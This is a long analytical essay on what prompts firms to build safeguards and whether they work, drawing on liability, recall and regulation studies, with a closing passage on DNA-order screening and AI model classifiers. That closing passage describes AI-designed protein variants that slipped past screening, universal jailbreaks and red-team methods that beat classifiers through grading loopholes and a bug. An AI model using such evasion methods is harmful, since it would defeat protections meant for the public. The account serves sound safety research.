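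Who bore the burdens and who benefited mattered more. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for the locks, but the armed forces bore what they saw as the real burden, the risk that a weapon would fail in war. The benefit went mainly to civilians and allies. The biologists lost time and some of their lead over rivals, but they would also have been the first people infected by anything that escaped, and they feared that Congress would impose stricter rules if they did nothing.

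A pause was also much easier in 1974, when no industry or army yet relied on recombinant DNA. By 1962 NATO's defence plans depended on nuclear weapons, so Kennedy could stop new transfers but could hardly bring the existing weapons home. Rules that require a safeguard before a developer releases an AI model are meant to keep the biologists' advantage by applying before customers depend on the model.

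The bacteria were also easier to test. Curtiss could withhold a nutrient and count the survivors, and the NIH had set a limit on survival. Lock designers had no such standard, because nobody could list everything a thief might try. According to Stevens, specialists at the National Security Agency spent about two weeks trying to pick the code of an early lock and failed, but a Sandia engineer, John Kane, later succeeded. Sandia then set up teams to attack its own designs. Those teams tested the hardware but not the handling of the codes, so they would not have caught a code that every crew already knew.

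## Statistical studies of what prompts firms to develop safety technology

A case history can't show whether a safeguard would have appeared without the accident or law that came before it. To find out, researchers need a comparison group, such as similar products that the accident or law did not affect. Economists have looked for such groups in studies of legal liability, publicity after accidents, and technology-forcing rules, which set limits that existing products can't yet meet.

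Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, define a risk-mitigating technology as any innovation that makes a harmful event less likely or less severe. This category, used by economists, is broader than safety technology. It includes airbags and speed limiters, but also surgical checklists and assembly lines that catch more defects. Most of the inventions in Galasso and Luo's data are safety technologies in the narrower sense.

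### Counting inventions with patents

These studies mostly measure invention by counting patents. Every application has a date, and patent offices sort applications into thousands of narrow technical classes, so a researcher can pick out the classes that concern safety and count the applications in each year.

Patent counts miss unpatented inventions, such as a warning message or a safer default setting. They give a trivial patent the same weight as an important one unless the researcher adjusts for how often later patents cite it. They also run a few years behind because patent offices are slow to grant patents. Most importantly, a patent is evidence that somebody invented something, but not that anybody used it or that fewer people got hurt. Patent studies can therefore help explain the invention lag but provide little information about the adoption lag.

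### Publicity after the CT scanner overdoses

A CT scanner combines X-rays taken from many angles into detailed images of the inside of the body. A chest scan delivers about 350 times the radiation of an ordinary chest X-ray. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital, Cedars-Sinai, disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans. Staff had set up a scanner wrongly the year before. The *New York Times* ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals and found that the scanners' manufacturers had broken no rules.

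The scare came as a surprise to the industry, which makes it a useful test. Galasso and Luo took the 140 patent classes for radiation diagnosis and identified eight that concern shielding, control of the dose or detection of faults. They compared these with the other 132, which cover other features of the same kinds of machine, from 2005 to 2015:

effect of the scare = change in the safety classes − change in the other classes.

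Subtracting the change in the other classes removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a squeeze on hospital budgets. From 2010 on, the average safety class gained 1.78 patents a year relative to the others. Without the scare it would have had about 1.63 a year, so its patenting was about 110 per cent higher. Across all eight safety classes, the increase was only about 14 patents a year.

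The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The true effect may be smaller, because many firms patent in both groups and may have moved researchers from other features to safety. When Galasso and Luo used medical implants or scanners without radiation as the comparison, the rise was between 56 and 87 per cent. It was 36 per cent when they also excluded every firm that patented both radiation safety and implants.

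Patenting dipped slightly in 2009 and 2010, and the difference between the groups became statistically significant only in 2013. New products arrived sooner. After 2010, manufacturers submitted about 30 per cent more radiation devices to the FDA than the trend in other devices would predict, and most of the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned dose. Many of the early improvements were simple, such as a display of the dose or an alarm when it exceeded a set level. The industry association published a standard for such checks in October 2010.

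The most effective improvement was iterative reconstruction, which starts with a guess at the image and corrects it repeatedly, producing a usable picture from much less radiation. Engineers had known the method since the 1970s but shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice of the image, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Manufacturers revived it after the scare and used it to cut doses by up to 90 per cent. Even on much faster computers, it was still slower than the usual method, and its unnaturally smooth images were harder for radiologists to read, but hospitals accepted these drawbacks once they cared more about dose. In this case, publicity did more to create demand for a method that had been shelved for thirty years than to produce a new one.

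Safety patents rose more at large companies, by about 280 per cent at the five biggest manufacturers compared with 110 per cent at smaller firms and other inventors. GE and Siemens offered iterative reconstruction in 2010, Toshiba and Philips in 2011, and Hitachi in 2015. GE and Toshiba had made the scanners involved in the overdoses, but the scare affected the whole industry, including Siemens and Philips, which had not.

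It also changed how hospitals used the machines. High-radiation examinations of Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, fell by about 20 per cent relative to other scans. Hospitals became about 25 per cent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Using the machines less and retiring old units sooner both reduce radiation exposure.

The main weakness is that the study covers a single scare, during which the FDA and Congress were also pressing the industry to act. Galasso and Luo reply that official recommendations covered only the simple checks and not iterative reconstruction. That is a good answer, although firms may have hoped to prevent stricter rules. The result might not hold for a hazard with no remedy already developed but unused. In Galasso and Luo's model, a scare always shifts research towards safety, but it is likely to increase research overall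 only if existing products are much less safe than science allows, and otherwise it may mostly shrink the market.

### Liability at moderate levels

Product liability law lets people injured by a product sue its manufacturer. A firm that expects to pay for injuries can save money with a safer design, but a new design may bring unfamiliar risks and new lawsuits.

Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* describes a 1993 study in which Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared what large American manufacturers paid for liability insurance with what they spent on research, using data from 1980 to 1984. Higher liability costs went with more research at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. At the average level, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15 per cent. The link was stronger for research on products than for research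 on manufacturing methods, which suggests that firms were redesigning their products.

However, research spending is a poor measure of safety research, and the study compares different firms instead of following the same firms through a change in the law. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, concedes that cause and effect are hard to separate. Industries with rapid technical change have high liability costs, so invention may lead to lawsuits as well as result from them.

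Viscusi is more pessimistic about the evidence than Galasso and Luo are. He argues that courts treat novel products harshly and make unpredictable awards. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, which linked limits on liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. But he and Moore found that the average firm of the early 1980s was in the range where liability encouraged research, so his objection applies mainly to firms facing extreme costs.

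Liability can also encourage firms to develop safety technology when it falls on a product's users. In a 2017 study that Brookings describes, Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patenting fell in states that limited doctors' malpractice liability, compared with states that did not. The fall was largest in specialties where doctors face the most claims. Doctors who fear lawsuits are more likely to buy a monitor that catches mistakes, even if nobody would sue the monitor's maker.

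### How lawsuits drove suppliers out of medical implants

In the 1980s Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each joint contained about five cents' worth, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the product. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

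DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In a survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, explain the decision with a simple model. Let *l* be the supplier's expected legal cost per unit sold, on a scale where 1 is the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit. The supplier's best choice is

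price = (1 + *l*)/2, which leads to sales of (1 − *l*)/2.

When the legal risk *l* is 0, the supplier sells to half the potential buyers. It sells to a quarter when *l* is 0.5 and leaves the market when *l* reaches 1. DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its revenue from jaw joints, so no realistic price could have kept it in the market. Leaving also cost it almost nothing, because implants were a tiny part of its business.

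Galasso and Luo measured the damage by comparing patent classes consisting mostly of implant inventions with other classes of medical device from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of all other implants was 36 per cent lower than the trend in other devices would predict. The yearly shortfall in 1995 was about four times that of 1990, as more suppliers withdrew. Implant patenting by American firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. This suggests that the shortage of materials caused much of the decline, since patients' fears would have affected both groups of firms. The suppliers' own research on polymers did not suffer.

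The study counts all implant patents, not just those that made implants safer, so it is weaker evidence about safety technology. Some of the missing devices might have hurt people. But the suppliers could not tell careful implant makers from reckless ones, so they refused to sell materials to either, including materials for pacemakers and heart valves.

Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers who take no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo offer this as an illustration, not as proof that the law worked. The episode supports placing liability on the firm that controls the design, if that firm can pay. Brookings notes that many AI and robotics firms, like the implant makers, are small and rely on large suppliers of general-purpose inputs.

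### What firms do while people are suing them

The newest study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024; published in an economics journal in 2026), tracked 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. Mass lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. In any year during a lawsuit, the sued firm was about 40 per cent less likely to submit a new product of the kind in dispute to the FDA. The drop was about half as large for other firms selling that kind of product.

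The firms under attack became more likely to patent safety inventions. A smaller share of the problems reported with their new devices involved death or injury, though nobody knows how often doctors used each device.

Firms resumed introducing new products at their earlier rate around the second year after a lawsuit ended, however long it had lasted. This suggests that they were waiting for the case to end, not only for their engineers to finish new designs. In some American states, lawyers can present a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Morrow (1994), in *Technology Issues and Product Liability*, described a similar worry among engineers about written records of design decisions. Liability may therefore shorten the invention lag while lengthening the adoption lag. Galasso and Luo suggest resolving lawsuits faster. Barring lawyers in every state from using a redesign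 as evidence of a defect would address the problem more directly.

Only 28 of the 2,089 product categories in the data had such lawsuits, and products that attract lawsuits may have other problems. Galasso and Luo dealt with this partly through an administrative accident. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden ones did not. When Galasso and Luo used this difference to isolate the effect of lawsuits, the estimated fall in new products was even larger.

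### Rules that existing cars could not meet

Unlike the 1893 railway act, which made companies fit devices that already worked, the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required technology that carmakers did not yet have. New cars had to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxide by 1976. Carmakers risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each car they sold in breach of the limits.

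The industry missed these deadlines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted a one-year extension in 1973, and Congress and the agency allowed further delays. A 1977 law moved the limits to 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit, which did not return to its original level until the mid-1990s. Even so, most new American cars had a catalytic converter by the 1975 model year, five years after the original law passed. The converter turns much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases.

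The threatened fine was so large that enforcing it could have shut down the country's biggest industry, and carmakers had reason to doubt that any government would do that. When the EPA granted the extension in 1973, it set interim limits, with stricter ones for California, so carmakers still needed better equipment by 1975. Honda had also shown the agency an engine that met the original 1975 limits, which made it harder for Detroit to argue that nobody could. A regulator's threat is more credible when it will actually impose the penalty and a rival firm has already met the standard.

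Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, examined the inventions that followed limits on car emissions, using patents on emission controls and a detailed history of the rules from 1970 to 1998. For an earlier version of the study, they also interviewed experts who had worked on the technology. They found that both carmakers and their parts suppliers invented and introduced more advanced controls. Unlike liability, which drove suppliers away from implants, the emission limits guaranteed suppliers a market.

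Every carmaker selling in the United States faced these limits, so it is difficult to know how many of the inventions would have been made without them. Inventions can also lead to stricter limits, because a regulator may tighten a limit after learning that someone can meet it.

Evidence from other industries is broadly similar, with some disagreement. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power-station exhaust. They concluded that regulation prompted more invention than public research money did, and that firms also responded to rules they merely expected. But according to Galasso and Luo's implant study, Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that environmental standards raised research spending but did not necessarily produce more successful patents.

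How far these findings carry over from pollution to injury depends on who is harmed and how easily the harm can be measured. Exhaust mostly harms people other than the car's buyer, so few buyers will pay extra to reduce it, whereas a scanner's radiation can harm the patient, so a hospital could advertise a low-dose scanner to nervous patients. Rules are therefore most needed where the victims are outsiders, as they often are when somebody misuses an AI model. But exhaust is easy to measure, because an inspector can run a car on a test bench and weigh what comes out. An AI safeguard has to stop people who keep trying new ways around it, so a technology-forcing rule for misuse needs a test that is updated as their methods change.

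### Prompts that come too late

Most of these prompts depend on people getting hurt. Newspapers wrote about scanners because hospitals had overexposed patients, and a lawsuit requires somebody to claim a loss, as in California's suit against OpenAI. Even the 1970 limits came after decades of smog. Such prompts, like learning from injuries, are of little use against rare and very large harms.

Liability is even weaker in such cases, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $1 million a year on a safeguard that would prevent the full $100 million of expected harm.

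Rules can come before an accident, since firms respond to limits they expect, but a legislature must first be persuaded to act on a harm it has not seen. Reports of near misses might help. The FDA's public database received 10.7 million reports between 1997 and 2020, and more than 60 per cent involved a malfunction without death or serious injury. Publishing such reports could put some of the pressure on firms that an accident would, without anyone being hurt, but none of these studies tests whether near misses alone are enough to make firms invent safeguards.

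## Statistical studies of harm after a dangerous product was modified

Researchers test whether a safeguard makes people safer by comparing harm before and after a product changed and estimating how much of the difference would have happened anyway. They have studied medicine bottles, cigarette lighters, cars and an opioid painkiller. Most of the safeguards against accidents worked, although people often became less careful. The change to the painkiller, which was meant to prevent misuse, led some users to switch to a deadlier drug.

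### Caps on medicine bottles

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 allowed the US government to require packaging that young children struggle to open, such as a cap that turns only when pushed down. The requirement took effect for aspirin in 1972 and for most oral prescription medicines in 1974.

Gregory Rodgers, of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's economics staff, studied how child-resistant packaging affected young children's deaths from prescription medicines. He accounted for changes in how much medicine Americans took and for the long decline in accidental deaths generally. The packaging cut yearly deaths by 45 per cent and had saved about 460 children since 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996).

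Adjusting for changes in a product's use can make a large difference to the estimated effect of a safety device. Young children's deaths from aspirin overdoses fell by 72 per cent after 1972, according to CPSC's *National Poison Prevention Week Reminds Consumers To Protect Young Children From Poisons*. But families were also using less aspirin, and in a later study Rodgers credited child-resistant caps with a reduction of only 34 per cent. If both figures covered the same years, deaths would have fallen by about 58 per cent without the caps.

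Viscusi, by contrast, had found in 1984 that safety caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, and that children's poisonings from painkillers in general had risen since 1972. He thought that parents had become less careful, and that this carelessness had spread to medicines without safety caps. Some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, while others left bottles within reach because they believed them "childproof". In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he found no clear evidence that the CPSC's actions had made products safer.

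Parents do defeat the caps. In a set of cases published by the CDC, the US public health agency, somebody had not closed the cap properly in 18 per cent of incidents and had moved the medicine to another container in 25 per cent.

Rodgers and Viscusi could both be right, because Rodgers counted deaths and Viscusi counted poisonings, most of which are minor. A cap that slows a toddler down may reduce the number of tablets swallowed without preventing the poisoning. Deaths are also the more reliable measure, because officials record nearly all of them but learn of a minor poisoning only if a parent seeks help. Most likely, carelessness offset some of the benefit but not all of it.

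### Lighters that small children cannot work

Before the lighter standard, according to the CPSC, children under five who played with lighters started more than 5,000 house fires a year in the United States, which killed about 150 people. The standard requires disposable lighters made or imported after 12 July 1994 to have a mechanism that at least 85 per cent of children in a test cannot operate. In one design, the user must press down a metal shield before the spark wheel will turn. A disposable lighter lasts two or three months, so the CPSC expected nearly every lighter in American homes to have the mechanism by late 1997.

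In *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard for child resistant cigarette lighters*, Smith, Greene and Singh (2002) collected fire department reports of fires that children had started with cigarette lighters. They used older children as the comparison group because smoke alarms and the decline of smoking should affect fires started by children of any age, while the standard is meant to stop only children under five.

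| Age of the child who started the fire | Fires reported, 1985–87 | Fires reported, 1997–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 80 | 144 |
| 5 or over | 33 | 154 |

The totals rose because the second survey gathered more reports. Before the standard, children under five started 2.4 fires for every one started by an older child; afterwards, they started 0.9. Adjusted for changes in population, this ratio fell by 58 per cent, with a margin of error from 38 to 77 per cent. Applied to national figures, that reduction implies that the standard prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998. The estimate is in line with the CPSC's forecast of about 100 deaths a year, but all three researchers worked for the CPSC.

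Viscusi and Dalafave (2022), in *The broad impacts of disposable lighter safety regulations*, used hospital emergency-room records from 1990 to 2019 and took adults as the comparison group. Relative to adults, lighter injuries fell by 71 per cent among the under-fives and by 38 per cent among children aged 5 to 17. The second figure suggests that Smith and colleagues underestimated the benefit, because they assumed that the standard did nothing for older children. If it also cut older children's fires by 38 per cent, the true reduction for the under-fives would be

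1 − (0.42 × 0.62) = 74 per cent,

which is close to the estimate from the hospital records.

The hospital study has only four years of data from before the standard. In those years the injury rate more than tripled among under-fives but rose by 38 per cent among adults, so part of the later fall may have been a return from an unusual peak. Still, two sets of records and two comparison groups point to a large effect.

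The standard did not cover long barbecue lighters. In 1998, children under five started about 800 fires with them, killing 20 people. A separate standard has covered these lighters since December 2000. People had disabled the mechanism on 13 of the 59 child-resistant lighters that investigators recovered from fires.

Parents also worried less about lighters that were child-resistant. In a field test that the manufacturer BIC commissioned in 1990, researchers gave these lighters to 200 households with young children. *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions* (Viscusi and Cavallo, 1994) reports that parents' concern about lighter safety fell by 37 per cent. But only 5 per cent of the children could work the new lighter, compared with 38 per cent for an ordinary one. Children would have had to get hold of lighters more than seven times as often to cancel that improvement.

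### How much safety drivers give back

Economists call this kind of relaxation risk compensation. People who feel better protected take more risks, which can be a sensible choice if the risk brings them something they want, such as a faster journey. Let e be the share of harm that a safeguard would prevent if nobody changed their behaviour, and b the proportional increase in dangerous events once people relax. The fraction of the original harm that remains is

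m = (1 − e)(1 + b).

The safeguard achieves nothing if b reaches e/(1 − e).

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset the benefit of safety devices by driving more dangerously. From the mid-1960s, federal rules required seat belts, padded dashboards, steering columns that collapse in a crash and other devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. Peltzman projected the death rate from the trend before the rules and found that the actual rate afterwards was no lower than the projection. In the national figures, fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died, which would be expected if protected drivers had become more aggressive. If deaths rise in proportion to dangerous driving, a 20 per cent increase in such driving would have been enough to cancel the benefit to occupants.

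Peltzman's result depends heavily on the projection, and a comparison between states did not show the same shift of deaths to pedestrians. Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman had counted pedestrians together with motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing quickly.

Later estimates of compensation range from almost none to nearly complete. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied the spread of compulsory seat-belt laws across American states and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had claimed. They found no significant sign that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. Clifford Winston and colleagues (2006) followed individual drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster. Failing to detect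 a benefit is weaker evidence than measuring its absence, so I would treat complete compensation as possible for some devices, not as the rule.

Drivers and parents who become less careful because of a safeguard are not trying to defeat it. They want to travel or light a cigarette, and they still can if the safeguard leaves the product useful. But someone who crushes a pill to get high wants to do what a crush-resistant pill is designed to prevent.

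### The reformulation of OxyContin

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, in 1996. Each pill held a large dose meant to last twelve hours, but people could crush it and snort or inject the whole dose at once. The replacement pill turned gummy instead of powdery when crushed. Purdue stopped shipping the old version on 5 August 2010 and began shipping only the replacement four days later. By December 2011, the old pills accounted for 0.6 per cent of OxyContin prescriptions. The invention lag was about 14 years, but the adoption lag was little more than one year because a single company made the product and patients used up the old supply.

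Self-reported misuse of OxyContin in a US national survey fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Some users learned to get around the reformulation by baking, freezing or soaking the pill, but this was probably too much trouble for most. Over the same period, the national death rate from heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

To test whether the new pill caused that rise, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed users to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common. In simplified form, the comparison is

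change in a state's heroin death rate = change common to all states + δ × earlier OxyContin misuse,

where δ measures the effect of the new pill.

Until 2010, heroin death rates were no higher in states with high OxyContin misuse than in other states, and they rose no faster. A gap opened in 2011 and kept widening. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Scaling this up, Alpert and colleagues attribute up to 80 per cent of the national growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013 to the reformulation. That figure is less certain than the comparison between states because it relies on predicting heroin deaths in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state exists.

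Other explanations fit less well. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, so broader campaigns against opioids are an unlikely cause. Heroin prices did not fall faster in the high-misuse states, and deaths from cocaine did not follow the same pattern. The result also held without Florida, where authorities were closing "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids freely. Some medical researchers pointed out that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010, but that rise was slight and doesn't explain the sudden acceleration.

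Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible date for a change in trend. The most likely date for heroin deaths was September 2010, the month after the reformulation. Shipments of oxycodone stopped growing in the third quarter of 2010, but none of the seven other opioids in the same federal records showed a significant downturn then. Most of Florida's crackdown on clinics came a year later, and Evans and colleagues estimate that it could explain at most a quarter of the increase in heroin deaths in the states those clinics had supplied.

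They also divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before 2010. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the reformulation in every group except the one where both drugs had been common. The contrast was clearest among states with high oxycodone use, where the reformulation appears to have helped only if heroin was scarce.

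Neither study detected a fall in total deaths nationwide. Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, and liken the result to Peltzman's. The data are too noisy to establish a one-for-one replacement, and a modest fall or rise in total deaths would also fit them. The reformulation looked worse with longer follow-up. In 2021 Powell and Pacula reported that total overdose deaths had grown faster in states with more misuse before the reformulation, as illegal drug markets expanded and the much stronger opioid fentanyl spread.

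### When switching cancels the benefit

Let the average danger of using the old product be 1. After the safeguard arrives, a share s of users switch to a substitute that is k times as dangerous. Everyone else faces an average danger of m, counting people who give up altogether as zero. Total harm falls if

s × k + (1 − s) × m < 1.

If the substitute is no more dangerous than the old product, this is true whenever m is below 1. If the substitute is more dangerous, harm falls only if

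s < (1 − m)/(k − m).

The table shows the largest share of users who can switch before total harm starts to rise.

| Danger of the substitute (k) | Safeguard removes all danger for the rest (m = 0) | Halves it (m = 0.5) | Cuts it by a fifth (m = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 3.3 times | 30% | 18% | 8% |
| 10 times | 10% | 5% | 2% |

For accidents, s is usually close to zero, so the safeguard works as long as risk compensation does not raise m to 1. The CPSC foresaw that some adults would find the new lighters awkward and go back to matches. But if m was 0.29, as the hospital records suggest, and matches were twice as dangerous as the old lighters, total harm would have risen only if more than 40 per cent of users had switched.

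With opioids, much less switching is needed for a safeguard to increase deaths. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15 per cent of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5 per cent of heroin users, so k, the ratio of the two risks, is about 3.3. Among 10,000 users of the old pill, 15 would die in a year. Suppose the new pill halves the risk for everyone who does not switch to heroin. If 10 per cent switch, about 12 people die, 3 fewer than with the old pill. If 25 per cent switch, about 18 die, 3 more than with the old pill.

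In a survey of people in treatment for drug abuse, a third of the OxyContin users said they had replaced it with other drugs after the reformulation, and 70 per cent of those had turned to heroin. Only 3 per cent had given up drugs. That puts s, the share who switched to heroin, at about 23 per cent, so the average danger for the others would have had to fall by about 70 per cent for the group to be safer overall.

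People in treatment are more likely to be addicted than other users. In the national survey, fewer than 1 per cent of people who had recently used painkillers recreationally said they had ever tried heroin, which would put s well below the limit. But the casual users who stopped were probably in less danger to begin with, and the added harm from a few heavy users who switch to heroin can outweigh the harm avoided by many casual users who stop. For someone who was already injecting crushed pills, though, heroin may be much less than 3.3 times as dangerous. An accurate calculation would apply the condition to each group separately, but nobody has the data for that.

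The danger of the substitute can also change after the safeguard is in place. If fentanyl doubled heroin's death rate, the limit would fall from 30 to 15 per cent even with a perfect pill. Governments can make the safeguard more likely to work by treating addiction, so that fewer people look for a substitute, or by restricting the substitute at the same time. The same reasoning applies when someone turns to an open-weight model after a guarded AI model refuses a request.

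When a product is addictive, a long lag makes users more likely to switch to a substitute. OxyContin had been on sale for 14 years when a hard-to-crush version came out in 2010, and many of the people who crushed the pills already depended on opioids. If the pills had been hard to crush in 1996, far fewer people would have had a reason to look for heroin. The new version may prevent some addictions among people who have never misused opioids, but Evans and colleagues estimate that in the long run this might save only about 120 lives a year.

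## Controlled tests of safeguards for DNA orders and AI models

Economists could measure the effect of the new OxyContin pill only by counting deaths afterwards. Researchers can test some safeguards against misuse sooner by attacking them, or paying others to, and counting how often the attacks work. Such a test takes weeks or months and needn't hurt anyone, but it measures only whether the safeguard stops an attempt, not whether the person then finds another way.

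### How synthesis companies check DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can order it from a company that makes DNA to specification. The company's software first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match above a set threshold. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software checks both the DNA and the protein it codes for. The protein check is necessary because several three-letter groups of DNA can specify the same protein building block, so two quite different stretches of DNA can produce an identical protein. Companies also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

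Under the usual rule, the software flags an order if its best match in the database is a known sequence of concern. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes how this rule flags some harmless genes because they come from a regulated organism, and how it can miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't closely resemble any known sequence of concern.

The software does well on familiar hazards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and classified at least 97 per cent of all sequences correctly, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. When the tools disagreed about a sequence, usually only one differed from the rest, and its developers had defined a dangerous sequence differently or used a different screening method.

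Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous orders, but it would also flag more harmless ones, and nearly all orders are harmless. If one order in 10,000 is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, staff would have to clear about 200 harmless orders for every dangerous one they found. False positives, meaning harmless orders or requests that a safeguard flags or blocks, limit how strict any of the safeguards in this section can be.

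### Proteins redesigned by AI

A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and AI design programs can propose a new sequence that should fold into almost the same shape as an existing protein. This undermines screening that looks for sequences similar to those of known dangerous proteins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The news site heise online reported that they used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, which failed to detect thousands.

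The Microsoft-led team then worked with the software's suppliers to update the databases and adjust the screening programs. In a second trial, the repaired tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. This figure can't be compared directly with the thousands of earlier misses because it excludes variants that were less likely to work. Wittmann and colleagues claim a large improvement only for variants more likely to keep the original protein's function.

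Even those variants are only predicted to work, because the team didn't make the proteins. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that laboratories have confirmed the function of only some proteins designed this way. The number of usable weapons somebody could have ordered is therefore lower than the number of variants that escaped.

Microsoft began the tests in 2023 and the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, so finding the weakness, repairing it and publishing took roughly two years. The suppliers had the repairs before publication. The researchers also withheld the altered sequences and some of their methods from the public version. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, holds that material and vets anyone who asks for it. Distributing the repairs first gave would-be attackers little time to exploit the published weakness, but it couldn't undo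 the earlier exposure, since the design programs were already public when the tests began. It also does nothing about orders placed with companies that haven't installed the repairs or don't screen at all.

A follow-up by the same group, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested the repaired software on redesigned sequences cut into short pieces. Two of the four tools reliably detected pieces of 50 DNA letters, enough to code for about 16 of a protein's building blocks. This was better than the standard in the American government's screening framework. The other two tools improved after a further upgrade.

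All these tests started from proteins already known to be dangerous. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considered it harder to predict which entirely new proteins would be dangerous. The software would have no known original to compare with an order for such a protein, so it would have to predict the protein's function.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Companies that run AI models face a similar problem. They train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request to get past the refusal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore added classifiers that check the conversation separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built them.

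Staff first write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted substances. The allowed content matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to block anything on a related subject.

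A language model without safety training then writes thousands of requests and answers of each kind. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text from contractors, then trains one classifier to judge the user's request and another to judge the model's answer. The second classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold, so users can still read an answer as the model writes it. The company can cover a new danger by changing the list and repeating the process.

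The main target was the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer about each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten with a probability of

0.6¹⁰ = 0.6 per cent.

A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because whatever works for the first step works for the rest.

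### Results for the first classifiers

In the first large test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and told the testers how the system was built. They submitted 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, although nine got that much detail on more than six of them.

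The most successful testers mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms. One apparent success came from a programming error that let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had triggered a stop. Faulty installation can also defeat a safeguard, as it did with the code wheels on Minuteman missiles.

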